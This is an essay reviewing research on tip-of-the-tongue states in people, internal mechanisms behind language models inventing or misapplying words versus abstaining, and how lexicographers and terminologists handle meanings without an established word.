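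The states recurred in 84 cases, and in 22 of these (26%) the student said exactly the same thing both times. When students twice said they didn't know a word, they repeated themselves 13% of the time. Thirteen of the 22 repetitions included something about the word's sound or spelling, compared with 7 of 57 for the unknown words, where students mostly repeated words with a related meaning.

Students repeated whole wrong words much less often than this suggests. Most of the repeated sounds and spellings were just a first letter, usually the right one, such as "o" for "onomatopoeia". Only nine of the 84 recurring states involved the same wrong word both times. These included "speedometer" for "odometer" and "planetorium", which isn't a word, for "planetarium". Oliver and Humphreys also couldn't rule out that the students may have simply remembered what they had said a week earlier.

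### Feeling sure of a word that doesn't exist

Psychologists also study a broader *feeling of knowing*, the sense that one would recognise an answer one can't recall, even if the word doesn't feel close. Hart showed in 1965 that people who predicted they would recognise an answer were more likely to do so. Pournaghdali, Schwartz and Soto (2025), in *Tip-of-the-Tongue and Feeling-of-Knowing Experiences*, concluded that both tip-of-the-tongue feelings and feelings of knowing also improve how well people judge the answers they later pick out.

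The tip-of-the-tongue feeling may come from the stored word itself, which is active enough to notice but not to say. Or people may infer that they know the word from whatever else comes to mind, such as facts about the topic. *Image Clarity Affects Tip-of-the-Tongue Rates for Faces* (2023) describes inference as the current theory. If the inference theory is right, people should sometimes have the feeling when there is no word to find.

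To test this, researchers need to know what people have learned, which is difficult with ordinary vocabulary. In *TOTimals*, Smith, Brown and Balfour (1991) avoided this problem by inventing animals. People studied pictures of the animals with their names, then tried to recall the names from the pictures, and reported tip-of-the-tongue states at rates of up to 45%. The feeling did indicate some knowledge of the studied names, because when people failed to recall a name, they were better at giving its first letter and recognising it afterwards if they had been in a tip-of-the-tongue state.

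Schwartz (1998), in *Illusory Tip-of-the-Tongue States*, also showed people fictional animals but gave names for only some of them. Some participants later had tip-of-the-tongue states for animals whose names they had never seen. In a second experiment, Schwartz mixed general-knowledge questions with ones that have no correct answer. All 31 participants had at least one tip-of-the-tongue state for an unanswerable question.

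That result may be less dramatic than it sounds, because it depends on how many unanswerable questions each person saw. If each person saw 20, and each question had an independent 20% chance of producing the feeling, about 99% of people (1 − 0.8²⁰) would have it at least once, even though four out of five questions produced no such feeling. The experiment therefore shows that illusory states are widespread among people, but not that they are the usual response to an unanswerable question.

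*Do We Know What We Know?*, a research poster by Hagood, Pierre and Fulton, used 20 unanswerable questions, including "What is the name of the planet Mercury's moon?" Mercury has no moon, but the question implies that it does, much as asking a model for the meaning of "entermolecule chemistry" implies that the term exists. Some of the 99 students first read that 75% of earlier participants had answered most of the questions correctly, and others read that only 25% had. Both groups had more illusory states relative to confirmed ones than students who read no figure, so the poster is weak evidence that high expectations create the feeling.

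In *The phenomenology of real and illusory tip-of-the-tongue states* (Schwartz and colleagues, 2000), people were more likely to recognise the right answer after a strong tip-of-the-tongue state than after a weak one.

None of these unanswerable items was a definition of a concept that lacks a word. Oliver and Humphreys did include ten fake definitions, and warned the students about them to encourage "don't know" answers. The first session alone must have produced 400 responses to these definitions, but the published results cover only the 70 real words. A rate for such definitions would be useful because chatbot users often write that they're sure there is a word for something. A user who is sure that English has a word for a bereaved parent may be having an illusory state, and a model that treats this certainty as evidence that the word exists is more likely to supply one that isn't established.

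### People who are stuck and models that have to answer

A person in a tip-of-the-tongue state usually gives no answer and says that the word won't come. The experiments made this response easy because the researchers described the state to participants in advance and gave them a way to report it, whereas many of the tests of models required a name. The difference in responses may therefore not mean that people have an inner warning that language models lack. If students had been required to write a word for every definition, some would probably have written "sympoon".

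A chatbot has to produce text, but it can write "There may be a word for this, but I can't recall it" instead of a name. A person can stop after remembering that a word starts with "s", while a model that has produced the first piece of a name has already begun its answer. Experiments on people can't show how much this difference matters or what makes a model start a name at all, because both questions are about how models generate text.

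The recall failures that Calderon and colleagues found in models resemble the human state in one respect. GPT-5 did better when it could choose from four options, just as people can recognise a word they couldn't produce. These similar results may have different causes, though. The two-stage account describes how people get from a meaning to speech sounds, and the evidence from models doesn't show that they have two separate stages.

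A model could also write that a word is on the tip of its tongue just because people write this. Psychologists check such reports by testing whether people who report the feeling are more likely to pick the right word from a list later. Researchers could test models the same way, as long as they include meanings for which no word exists. If a model reported the feeling just as often for those, its reports would be of little use in judging whether a word exists.

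The user's memory offers some protection against fabricated answers, because people in a tip-of-the-tongue state can often tell that a suggestion is wrong. It is less clear how well this works for invented terms. Brown and McNeill wondered what would happen if an experimenter read out "sekrant" or "saktint" instead of "sextant". A person who has stored only the first and last letters should accept the fake word, while a person who has a faint memory of the whole word should reject it. Brown and McNeill leaned towards the faint memory explanation, since people sometimes find the word without help, but they never ran the test. A user who remembers only that the word starts with "s" and ends with "t" might therefore accept "sekrant" from a chatbot.

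## Why would a model give a name instead of saying it has none?

A model can begin its reply to a reverse query with a name or with something like "I don't know". The choice depends largely on how it scores the possible first tokens, and researchers can read and change those scores while the model answers. These experiments point to two separate problems. A model can score a wrong word above the right one, and it can score a name above an abstention when it should abstain. None of the experiments used reverse dictionary queries, so applying their findings to made-up words takes some inference.

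### Supplying the first token

People in a tip-of-the-tongue state often find the word once they hear its first sound. In *First-Token Cueing as a Behavioral Probe of Recall Failures in LLMs*, Sok, Yeom and colleagues (2026) tested a similar cue on 16 open models ranging from 270 million to 72 billion parameters.

Each model first answered trivia questions without help. It then answered the same questions again, but this time its reply already started with the first token of the right answer, and the model continued from there. For example, if a model had called the tip of a shoelace an "eyelet", its second reply would start with "ag", and the model would have to add "let". The main results exclude one-token answers, because the first token would be the whole answer.

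The cue corrected between 21.6% and 48.6% of each model's errors. For 13 of the models, including the two largest, it corrected between 40% and 50%. Larger models made fewer errors, but the cue corrected about the same share of them. This fits Calderon and colleagues' finding that strong models often store facts they fail to recall. The cue also turned right answers into wrong ones, ranging from 4.2% of right answers for Llama 3.1 70B to 37.2% for the smallest model.

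The models' uncertainty at the first token also helped to predict their errors. Sok and colleagues measured this uncertainty by entropy, which is higher when the probability is spread over more tokens. In a random pair of one wrong and one right answer, the wrong one had the higher first-token entropy about 60% to 85% of the time, depending on the model and the questions, compared with 50% for guessing. In Llama 3.1 8B, the first token's entropy alone predicted errors nearly as well as the average entropy over the whole answer, while the entropy of the second or third token did much worse.

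In control tests, the cue helped only when it was the right token. A random token in the same position lowered accuracy in all 16 models, by 22.7 points on average. In tests on Llama 3.1, a plausible but wrong first token also lowered accuracy, and a generic opening made no difference.

However, the right first token is also a hint. A model that is told that the host city of the 1900 Olympics starts with "P" could guess Paris without having stored the fact. To separate the two explanations, Sok and colleagues paired questions with the same type of answer, such as two that ask for a city, and swapped the first tokens of their answers. They used questions for which the right first token wasn't among the model's likely candidates, and compared tokens that the model had rated about equally probable. If the right token were only a hint, the model should continue both tokens with equal confidence.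 The four models tested continued the right one more confidently in 60% to 67% of cases. They therefore had some information connecting the question to the right token, but the hint may still account for much of the improvement.

That information was rarely enough to find the answer without help. In Llama 3.1 8B, trying each of 36 possible first characters produced a correct candidate for two-thirds of the questions, but the model was usually more confident when continuing its own wrong start than when producing the correct candidate.

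When the models were given the wrong start to a reply, most of their new answers were still of the right type. For example, if a model is asked for an Olympic host city and its reply already starts with "L", it will probably write "London". So once a reply begins with part of a name, the model tends to complete a plausible one. But the prompt asked for only the exact answer, so the study can't show how often the models would have declined to answer if the prompt had allowed it.

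### How a common word can beat the right one

Before a model calculates probabilities, it gives every token a raw score called a *logit*. Ruscio and Thompson (2026), in *On the Tip of the Tongue: Why LLMs Hallucinate Answers They Can Decode*, use these scores to explain why a model picks the wrong first token. Their *selection margin* is

M = z(right token) − z(strongest rival)

where z is the logit and the strongest rival is the highest-scoring other token that contains a letter or digit. If M is positive, the right token wins. If it is negative, the rival does.

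Each logit has two parts. The baseline is the score that the token gets from the model's average internal state across many questions. The rest comes from how the state for this particular question differs from the average. Suppose someone asks for the word for a small flat-bottomed boat used in China, and "samp" is the first token of "sampan". With invented numbers, the scores might be:

| First token | Baseline | From this description | Total |
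|---|---|---|---|
| "canoe" | 4 | 5 | 9 |
| "samp" | 1 | 7 | 8 |

The description adds 2 more points to "sampan" than to "canoe", but "canoe" is a more common word and starts 3 points higher. The margin for "sampan" is therefore 8 − 9 = −1, and the model answers "canoe". If these were the only two tokens, "canoe" would have a probability of about 73%, since a logit difference of 1 makes a token about 2.7 times as likely.

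Ruscio and Thompson tested the account on eight models with 1 to 8 billion parameters, using 500 factual questions. The baseline favoured the wrong token in 67% to 82% of the failures, and tokens with higher baselines tended to be more frequent. But when they removed the part of the internal state associated with frequency, the models chose the right token in only 1.7% to 5.4% of failures. My invented example overstates the role of frequency, because in it the baseline alone decides the result.

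Raising the score of the right token worked much better. Ruscio and Thompson changed the model's final internal state so that it supported the right token as strongly as it typically did when the model answered correctly. The right token then scored highest in 83% to 92% of failures, compared with at most 0.6% after a random change of the same size. In five other models from the Qwen3 family, the figure ranged from 47% to 85%. More support for the right token would therefore have corrected most of these first tokens, but this doesn't show what caused the errors. The method can't fix a chatbot's answers, because it requires knowing the right token in advance.

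Even with the right first token in place, only 30.5% to 38.0% of the failures in the eight main models ended in a correct answer. A word can still go wrong at any later token. A reply that starts with "samp" could end as "sampler", a real word with another meaning, or as a string that nobody uses, like the "sympoon" that one of Brown and McNeill's students wrote down. Sok and colleagues found that even when the cue was the complete answer, Llama 3.1 8B sometimes kept writing, so that "Cow" became "Cowpox".

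A prompt's format can also determine whether the model produces the right token. For each of the eight models, Ruscio and Thompson found between 18 and 45 cases where it answered a question correctly in one format but not in another. They copied the internal state from the successful attempt into the failed one, about three-quarters of the way through the network. This corrected the first token in 56% to 89% of cases, while copying a state from a different question did so in at most 12%. Someone who gets a wrong word from a chatbot may therefore get the right one by asking again in a different format.

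We can learn little from these results about how often the model lacked the answer altogether. A classifier reading the model's middle layers ranked the right token above several wrong ones in 27% to 31% of failures, compared with 10% to 15% for a control classifier trained on shuffled labels. In some of the remaining failures, the model may have had nothing useful stored, in which case the best reply would have been "I don't know".

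### Answering or abstaining

*The Commit-Abstain Circuit* (Nguyen, Xu and colleagues, 2026) compared the highest logit among tokens that begin an answer with the highest among tokens that begin a reply such as "I don't know". Before the model had written anything, the difference predicted in 97.6% of cases whether it would answer or abstain.

The questions included some with no definitive answer, some about passages that don't contain the answer, and some multi-step questions with a necessary document removed. Across ten models with 3 to 14 billion parameters, the scores favoured an answer for 27% of the unanswerable questions on average, with a range of 11% to 41%.

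Nguyen and colleagues looked for the parts of a model responsible for the choice between answering and abstaining. They attached an adjustable gate to each attention head, which moves information between positions in the text, and to each MLP layer, which processes the information at each position. A gate can let a component's output through, weaken it or block it. They first adjusted the gates to make the model favour answering answerable questions and abstaining on the others. They then applied pressure to open all the gates in one run and to close them all in another. They classed components as promoting answers if their gates stayed open under pressure to close, and as promoting abstention if their gates stayed closed under pressure to open.

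In every model, these components made up a small share of the total, between 2.0% and 11.8%. Those that promoted answers tended to come earlier in the network than those that promoted abstention, which had most of their effect in roughly the last fifth of it, often too late to reverse the preference for answering that had built up.

Nguyen and colleagues checked this by strengthening each group up to threefold:

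| | Abstained on answerable questions | Answered unanswerable questions |
|---|---|---|
| No change | 32.0% | 29.6% |
| Answer-promoting components strengthened | 21.0% | 41.8% |
| Abstention-promoting components strengthened | 41.5% | 19.7% |

Both changes worked as expected, but the first worked better. Strengthening the first group tenfold almost eliminated unnecessary abstention, but the model still answered many unanswerable questions even after a thousandfold increase in the second group's strength.

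Removing the answer-promoting components changed 31.7% of decisions from abstaining to answering and only 3.4% the other way, although it should have made the models abstain more. The models also became much worse at distinguishing answerable questions from unanswerable ones. These components therefore seem to carry information about whether a question has an answer, as well as promoting answers.

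The researchers found similar components in two larger models, with 27 and 35 billion parameters. A small classifier that read these components was more accurate than the models' own scores at judging whether a question was answerable. So the models contained useful information that their replies didn't fully reflect. The study excludes wrong answers to answerable questions, so it is more relevant to cases where no word exists, such as a word for a bereaved parent, than to cases where a model fails to produce an existing word, such as "aglet".

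Itai, Hirako and Yamagiwa (2026), in *Abstention Direction in Large Language Models*, looked for a *direction*, a pattern of internal activity that they could add or subtract. They wrote pairs of questions that differed in one detail, such as who wrote *Pride and Prejudice* and who wrote a novel that doesn't exist. They computed the direction as the average difference in activity between the two questions in each pair. In Qwen3-4B, adding it in the middle layers made the model abstain more, and subtracting it had the opposite effect. They repeated the experiment on a second small model but no larger ones.

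They also found directions for ambiguous questions and for harmful requests, and the three partly overlapped. When they subtracted the direction for harmful requests, Qwen3-4B answered a question about a fictional film role by inventing an actress called Emily Lacey. Before the change, its reasoning had been that it didn't recall the character. A developer who tries to make a model refuse fewer harmless requests could therefore also make it fabricate more, at least in a model like this one.

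Whether a small model declines to answer can also depend on a superficial cue. Kazei (2026), in *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models*, put 784 factual questions to Qwen3-1.7B. The model declined to answer 147, all about events after its training data ended. Nearly all the questions about that period mentioned a year. The model never declined an obscure question about earlier events, although it got about two-thirds of those wrong. It seems to have declined because a question mentioned a recent year, not because it was uncertain of the answer.

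Kazei then made the model start its replies like refusals, either by changing its internal state or by supplying the opening words. Each method produced complete refusals only about a third of the time, and otherwise the model went back to giving an answer. Nguyen and colleagues found that the first token is a good predictor of what a model does on its own, but forcing a cautious opening doesn't guarantee abstention.

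### Familiar words in the question

An unfamiliar name in the question might be one signal to a model that it lacks the answer. *Do I Know This Entity?* (Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues, 2024) used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a model's activity down into many features, only a few of which are active at once. In Gemma 2 2B, the paper found one feature that was active on names the model recognises, such as the Beatles song "Yellow Submarine", and another that was active on names it doesn't, such as the invented "Turquoise Submarine". The same two features also distinguished recognised from unrecognised films, cities and basketball players.

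When the researchers strengthened the "unknown" feature, the model declined to answer almost every question, including one about a famous basketball player. Strengthening the "known" feature made it invent facts about a player who doesn't exist. They found similar but weaker effects in Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B.

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) traces a related mechanism in Claude 3.5 Haiku, an Anthropic model from 2024. Features that lead to replies like "I can't answer" seem to be active by default when a user asks a question. If the model recognises a name, "known" features suppress them. Haiku answered "Basketball" when asked which sport Michael Jordan plays. When asked the same about Michael Batkin, a name it didn't recognise, it apologised and declined, even though the prompt told it to answer in one word. When Lindsey and colleagues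 activated the "known" features for Batkin, the model named a seemingly random sport.

However, a model can recognise a name without knowing the answer. When Lindsey and colleagues asked Haiku to name a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher, it gave the title of a famous paper that he didn't write. Some of the "known" features were active, and when the researchers suppressed them strongly enough, the model declined to answer. It also declined without any intervention when they asked about a less famous researcher.

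These results suggest a *familiarity hypothesis* about the two directions of lookup. A forward query such as "What does 'sonnower' mean?" contains the unknown word, which could activate the features for unfamiliar terms and lead the model to abstain. A reverse query such as "What is the word for the tip of a shoelace?" might contain only words the model recognises, even if it can't produce "aglet". Those familiar words might suppress the tendency to decline, as Karpathy's name did, and the model would then supply a name.

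Extending this to reverse queries is an inference. The studies of familiarity features mostly used questions that name a person, place or work and ask for facts about it. The Karpathy question is the closest case, since it gives something familiar and asks for a title, but it is only one example. Lindsey and colleagues also had to change the features by unusually large amounts to see effects, and activating the "unknown name" features wasn't enough to make Haiku decline the question about Jordan. They conclude that they found only part of the mechanism.

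Some other results fit the hypothesis. In the study by Itai and colleagues, questions with fictional names produced clearly different activity in the middle layers from questions with real names. The difference between ambiguous and precise questions was less clear, although the model should have abstained on the ambiguous ones too. A vague reverse query, such as a request for "a word for a feeling about the past", also contains no unusual name to mark it as a problem. Kazei's model likewise declined only when the question contained something noticeable.

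Models often fabricate answers even when a question contains an unfamiliar word, though. Brzezinka (2026), in *Does Bielik Know What It Doesn't Know?*, asked four Polish models about 42 famous athletes, 42 obscure ones and 42 invented ones. The models' internal activity distinguished the famous names from the invented ones almost perfectly before they wrote anything. Yet in 2,520 answers they declined only twice and hedged once. *Relational Linearity is a Predictor of Hallucinations* (2026) also reports that models often gave definite answers about invented subjects. It suggests that some kinds of question make it easy to produce a plausible answer without knowing the fact. Reverse queries may be one such kind, since a model can build words like "actorive".

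A follow-up by Brzezinka, *Graded Entity-Familiarity Readouts in Language Models* (2026), showed that familiarity can affect abstention in a model that sometimes declines. Changing one direction in Gemma-4-12B raised its refusal rate on famous athletes from 24% to 100% and lowered the rate on unfamiliar ones from 73% to 0%. It was the only one of the twelve models studied that declined questions without intervention. An unknown word in a forward query can therefore help only if the model has learned to abstain when given one.

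Researchers could test the hypothesis by asking a model for ordinary words that it sometimes fails to produce and measuring how active the familiarity features are while it reads each description. If the hypothesis is right, the features should be about equally active for the words it can produce and those it can't, and weakening them should make the model abstain more on both. If the features are instead less active for the words it can't produce, the model has a warning signal even though every word in the question is familiar.

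### Many candidates as a warning sign

A reverse query may also give a model a clearer signal of its own ignorance than a forward query does. If the model doesn't know the word for the tip of a shoelace, it may divide the probability among "eyelet", "grommet", "ferrule" and other words. This uncertainty is visible at the first token of the reply, because that token is already part of the answer. The reply to a forward query is a definition, which usually begins with a word like "a" or "the" whether or not the model knows the meaning.

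A wide spread of probability across names can even lead the model to abstain. Suppose eight names each have a 10% probability as the first token, and "I", as the start of "I don't know", has 20%. Software that always picks the most likely token will pick "I", although the names together have 80%. If one wrong name has 60% instead, the software will pick that name. Many chatbots choose tokens at random in proportion to their probabilities, so in the first case they would start a name four times out of five. A wide spread also doesn't help if the model gives "I" almost no probability.

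The experiments give this argument some support. First-token entropy predicted errors in all 16 models that Sok and colleagues tested. Brzezinka also sampled five answers to each question, grouped them by meaning and measured how widely they were spread. For well-known athletes, this distinguished right answers from wrong ones better than the simple measures of familiarity did. In the best case, when a wrong answer was compared with a right one, the wrong answer had the wider spread 87% of the time. Familiarity seems to indicate whether the model has encountered the subject, while disagreement between answers is a better indicator of whether a particular answer is correct.

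But a spread of candidates can also mean that several words fit. If a model gives "talkative", "loquacious", "garrulous" and "voluble" 25% each, the entropy is 2 bits, the same as for four equally likely wrong guesses. Grouping answers by meaning could help, because the four adjectives are near-synonyms while an eyelet and a ferrule are different things. It is harder to detect an error when the model strongly favours one wrong word, because there is then very little spread. In Kazei's tests, the average probability per token was about 90% for right answers and 86% for wrong ones, with a large overlap. The five most confident made-up answers averaged around 95%.

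In reverse queries, the familiar words in a description might make a model more likely to answer, while uncertainty between candidates might make it less likely to. It isn't known which effect is stronger, and the balance probably differs between questions. A model seems especially likely to confidently misapply a term when the description has an obvious but wrong candidate, such as "orphan" for something to do with a death in the family, because the words are familiar and there is little uncertainty between candidates.

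### Questions that assume a word exists

The question "What is the word for a parent whose child has died?" assumes that such a word exists. Linguists call this assumption a *presupposition*. To answer well, a model has to reject the assumption and say that English has no established word, which is harder than just failing to find one.

Models have trouble with false assumptions in general. Nguyen and colleagues cite large evaluations in which even leading models did not reliably decline to answer questions with false premises. Neither larger models nor longer reasoning reliably solved the problem in those evaluations.

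Lindsey and colleagues found that the "can't answer" features in Claude 3.5 Haiku are active both when the model says it lacks information and when it corrects or questions a user's premise. If these two replies share part of a mechanism, anything that suppresses "I don't know" could also suppress "there is no such word". The researchers didn't test this on vocabulary questions.

A forward query makes the same kind of assumption, but the model can at least notice that "sonnower" is unfamiliar. When a user describes a meaning that has no word, the query contains no unfamiliar word to notice. A model can know that English has no word for a bereaved parent only if it has learned this from text that says so or has good grounds to infer it from the words it knows. Few people have written about most other gaps, so a model would have much less evidence of them. According to *PhantomBench*, models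 are also more likely to make things up about concepts that are rarer in their training data.

The wording of a reverse query can also change which first tokens are natural. "What is the word for this?" assumes that a word exists, so the most direct reply is a name. "Is there a word for this?" can naturally be answered "Yes" or "No", which probably makes it easier for a model to deny that a word exists. Fabrication is still possible, because a model that begins with "Yes" will usually have to give a name next, and it may not have one. A model that has learned to be cautious could also wrongly answer "No" about the tip of a shoelace, which is called an aglet. A neutral request, such as "If there is an established word for this, tell me what it is, and otherwise say that you don't know of one", allows for both possibilities without requiring the model to decide whether the word exists before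 trying to find it.

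## How do dictionary makers and terminologists handle a meaning without a settled word?

Editors of dictionaries and term banks regularly face the problem that a reverse query poses for a model, and they have published rules for handling it. Most of these rules cover what an entry must include besides a word's meaning, such as whether anyone still uses the word.

### Several words instead of one

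Peter Mark Roget published his thesaurus in 1852 for people who have an idea and want the word for it. He sorted English vocabulary under 1,000 numbered headings. Someone who wants the word for a person who owes money can look up "liable" in the alphabetical index, turn to heading 806, "Debt", and find "debtor" among entries such as "liability" and "run up a bill".

Roget gave no definitions, so readers have to recognise the right word when they see it or look up the candidates in an ordinary dictionary. Some other synonym dictionaries explain how the words differ, and the *Historical Thesaurus of English* (2009) gives the date when each word took on a given meaning.

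Offering a list of candidates is a weaker claim than giving a single answer. "Orphan" and "widow" belong in a list of words about losing a family member, but either would be a misapplied term as the answer to "What is the word for a parent whose child has died?" But a thesaurus, like an automatic reverse dictionary, can't show readers that the word they want doesn't exist, so they may think they have overlooked it.

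### Evidence that people use a word

Merriam-Webster's editors collect *citations*, each consisting of a word, a passage that contains it and details of the source. They have nearly 17 million. Merriam-Webster's *How a Word Gets Into the Dictionary* gives three criteria for adding a word:

- **Frequent use:** people keep using the word over time.
- **Widespread use:** it usually appears across industries or regions, so an average adult is likely to come across it.
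- **Meaningful use:** people use the word to mean something. One famous "longest word in the dictionary" fails this test because people mention it only as an example of a long word.

None of these criteria has a numerical threshold. Emily Brewster, an editor at Merriam-Webster, told the language site Word Smarts that they are intentionally vague. A new word usually takes five or even ten years to enter the dictionary, but "COVID-19" entered 34 days after it was coined. According to an older Merriam-Webster help page, editors may keep a word out of a general dictionary if all its citations come from a single source or from specialists in one field. An unabridged dictionary has more room, so its editors accept words with fewer citations.

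The citations also have to support the particular meaning. Many examples of "eyelet" meaning the hole for a shoelace wouldn't make it the name for the lace's tip. But existing words gain new meanings, as "mouse" and "cookie" did with computers, and Merriam-Webster's editors find these much harder to spot than new words. The first person to call a computer device a "mouse" was using an old word in a way no dictionary recorded. From a single answer, a reader can't tell a new meaning like this from a misapplied term without evidence that other people use the word that way.

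Wiktionary does have a numerical rule, quoted by the education magazine Tes, which requires at least three independent uses in permanently recorded media, spanning at least a year. Independence can be hard to judge. Jane Austen used "noonshine", a playful word for a midday snack, in two letters of 1808. According to Hertford College, Oxford, the third quotation for the word in the Oxford English Dictionary (OED) comes from a 1993 Washington Post article that refers to Austen's usage. Rips's post about "actorive" raises a similar problem because it put the word on a public website, but only to discuss it as a model's invention.

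The OED also records words on far less evidence than Merriam-Webster would want. The Life of Words' *Acrasial Philogamy* counts over 42,000 headwords in the 1989 edition that rest on a single quotation. It adds that the editors included "acrasial" but left out "philogamy", which had exactly as much evidence. In the Spectator, Dot Wordsworth quotes the OED's remark that "abrasure" has been waiting for a second example since 1827.

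A dictionary is therefore an imperfect test of whether a model has invented a word. A word may be missing because few people outside one region or profession use it, and Merriam-Webster says such words are "still real words". Others fall out of use before editors add them. *Temporal Labels*, a study of how dictionaries mark old vocabulary, cites a count by Algeo of 3,565 English words first recorded between 1944 and 1976. Only 1,515 of them, or 42%, were in either of two American dictionaries from the late 1980s. On the other hand, a model that offers "abrasure" hasn't invented a word, but few readers would know it.

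### Labels for old, rare and local words

Dictionary editors use labels to warn readers that a word is in limited use. In Merriam-Webster's *Usage Labels*, "obsolete" means there is no evidence of use since 1755, and "archaic" means that a once common word now appears only sporadically or in special contexts. Regional labels name a place, such as "New England" for "pung", a box-shaped sleigh.

The OED can show exactly how thin its evidence is. Oxford University Press's *Key to symbols and other conventions* explains that a small 1 after "rare" means the editors had only one example from a printed source, and a small 0 means they had none.

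"Overmorrow" shows why a label alone may not be enough. The word isn't obsolete by Merriam-Webster's definition, because a translator used it in 1880. Wiktionary marks it as archaic, but Merriam-Webster reserves that label for words that were once common, and "overmorrow" may never have been. Oxford Languages' *Labelling our datasets* defines "archaic" by where a reader might still find the word, such as in religious books or films set in the past. *Temporal Labels* also says that the differences between labels aren't always clear or well explained in dictionaries. A chatbot can avoid the problem by describing the word's use in a full sentence.

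These labels apply to the word, not the thing it names. People stopped wearing farthingales, the hooped supports that held out skirts in the sixteenth century, but "farthingale" is still the current English word for them. If someone describes one and asks for its name, the answer needs no warning.

### A word that nobody had used

Lexicographers have also accidentally published invented terms, which they call *ghost words*. Merriam-Webster's *How a Ghost Word Appeared in the Dictionary* tells the story of the best-known example, "dord".

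On 31 July 1931, a chemistry consultant sent the publisher of *Webster's New International Dictionary* a slip saying that density could be abbreviated "D or d". On slips for new entries, editors left spaces between the letters of the headword to make room for stress marks, so someone read "D or d" as a single four-letter word and marked it for bold type. Another editor added a pronunciation. In 1934, the dictionary's second edition defined "dord" as density, in physics and chemistry.

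The entry for "dord" had no etymology, and the company's files contained no example of anyone using the word. Smithsonian Magazine recounts that an editor became suspicious in 1939, looked for the word's origin, and found that it had none. The editor marked the correction "Imperative, urgent!", but "dord" didn't disappear completely until 1947.

"Dord" came from a misreading at Merriam-Webster, not from a failed search for a word meaning density. Like "actorive", it was plausible enough to be accepted. The pronunciation in its entry made it look more like a real word without adding any evidence that it was one, and a fluent definition or etymology can do the same for a term a model invents. A search for the word's source exposed the error. Before the correction, anyone who looked up "dord" in that dictionary would have found it listed as a real word.

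### Starting from the concept

Terminologists, who standardise the vocabulary of technical and official fields, work from meaning to word, as in a reverse query. Under the International Organization for Standardization's standard *Terminology work* (2022), they identify a concept, work out how it relates to others, define it and assign terms to it.

Terminologists prefer definitions that name the next broader concept and then give the characteristics that distinguish the defined concept from its neighbours. In ISO's *Terminology work and terminology science* (2019), for instance, an optical mouse is a computer mouse that detects movement with light sensors, while a mechanical mouse uses rollers and a ball. Someone who knows only that the device is a computer mouse can't choose between the two terms. A model could use the same analysis to decide which detail to ask for when a description is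 too vague.

One concept can have several terms, and terminologists rate them. The guidance for IATE, the European Union's term bank, describes five ratings in IATE's *Other TL fields*:

| Rating | Meaning |
|---|---|
| Preferred | The best term for EU texts |
| Admitted | Correct, but better synonyms exist |
| Deprecated | In wide use or in a seemingly authoritative source, but incorrect or unsuitable |
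| Obsolete | A former term for the concept |
| Proposed | Suggested but not yet fully adopted |

IATE's editors keep deprecated terms in the database so that a translator who comes across one can look it up and find the right term. Similarly, when a user has probably seen a common mistaken term, a chatbot can mention it and give the right one.

When a language has no term for a concept, IATE's editors may suggest one. *Term and related mandatory fields* tells them to propose "well-founded solutions" and to state in a note that the term is new. If an organisation has no official name in a language yet, they can enter a provisional one, mark it as proposed and explain why.

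Each term also has a reliability rating of up to four stars. A new term that no competent body has approved normally gets two, as does a term on which sources conflict. Four stars mean that experts widely accept the term or that an authoritative source confirms it.

This rating combines how well the term matches the concept with how trustworthy its sources are, so a low score could indicate a real term that doesn't quite fit or a term with hardly any evidence behind it. In a model's answer, the first problem could lead to a misapplied term and the second to an invented one, so it would be more useful to express the two doubts separately. The stars can also be wrong, because many entries automatically received three stars when the EU merged its older databases to create IATE, and some of them don't meet the criteria.

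### Searching for lexical gaps

A dictionary lists only the words a language has, so one way to find the words it lacks is to compare it with another language. Jung, Shin and Bergen (2026), in *EVOKE*, compiled 1,427 Korean and 1,399 English words related to emotion. Two bilingual speakers used bilingual dictionaries and compared definitions in monolingual ones to judge whether each word had a single-word equivalent in the other language.

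*Discovering Lexical Gaps Using Embeddings from Multilingual LLMs*, by a team that includes two of the same researchers, tested whether software could find the gaps by comparing vectors. The team took adjectives that native speakers had accepted in both "I feel X" and "I am X" and put each one into "I am X" or its Korean counterpart. They ran the sentences through language models trained only on Korean and English, extracted a vector for each word, and looked for the closest word in the other language. A word with no equivalent should have a less similar nearest neighbour than a word that has one.

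Some words are fairly close to everything, which would make them look like good translations. The researchers corrected for this with a score called CSLS:

CSLS = 2 × cos(x, y) − r(x) − r(y)

Here cos(x, y) is the cosine similarity between a word and its neighbour, and each r is one word's average similarity to its ten closest words in the other language. A pair with a cosine of 0.8 scores 0.4 if both averages are 0.6, but only 0.1 if both are 0.75, because many other words are then nearly as close.

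The test data contained 209 Korean words with an English equivalent and 19 without, and 235 English words with a Korean equivalent and 27 without. The researchers compared the words in 4,000 vector spaces for each language, produced by different models, layers, transformations and random splits of the data. Words without an equivalent tended to have lower scores in 94% of the spaces for Korean and 97% for English. A classifier that combined the scores found 18 of the 19 Korean words without an equivalent and 26 of the 27 English ones. It missed "lovesick" and a Korean word with two meanings, only one of which lacks an English equivalent.

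But the classifier also flagged many words that do have an equivalent. Given a random gap word and a random non-gap word, it rated the gap word more likely to be a gap 81% of the time for Korean and 76% for English. Given how many gaps it found, these percentages imply that it wrongly flagged at least 30 of the 209 Korean words and 49 of the 235 English ones, so at most 38% of the flagged Korean words and 35% of the flagged English words were real gaps. The researchers recommend using the method to draw up a shortlist for bilingual experts to check.

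Even the number of gaps found may be somewhat optimistic. The researchers chose the classifier's settings after comparing results on the same words, and with other settings it found as few as 11 Korean gaps and 19 English ones. They tested only emotion words, in one pair of languages.

The method is also limited for reverse queries because it needs a word in one language to start from, so it can't discover a concept that neither language has named. The nearest neighbour is also an unreliable answer, since for words outside the training data that do have an equivalent, it was the right translation only about 42% of the time under the best conditions.

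A blank in a lexical database is also weak evidence that a language lacks a word. The researchers considered using KorLex, a Korean counterpart to WordNet, in which some concepts have a word in only one of the two languages. Some of those blanks turned out to be unfinished entries, including one for a Korean word that translates easily as "safe" or "vault". A model's claim that "English has no word for this" is similarly weak evidence if it rests only on the model's failure to find one.

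### When a translation has no equivalent

The editor of a bilingual dictionary can't leave out the translation, because readers have already found the foreign word and want to know how to translate it. Editors have four common solutions.

One option is to paraphrase the meaning, which can be accurate but is often too long to use in a sentence. Another is to borrow a foreign word and explain it. Jung and colleagues do this with the Korean *han*, which they explain as unresolved resentment, grief and anger. The Swiss Center for Affective Sciences' *Emotions of the World, a World of Emotions* keeps *fago*, a word from the Micronesian island of Ifaluk, and describes it as compassion.

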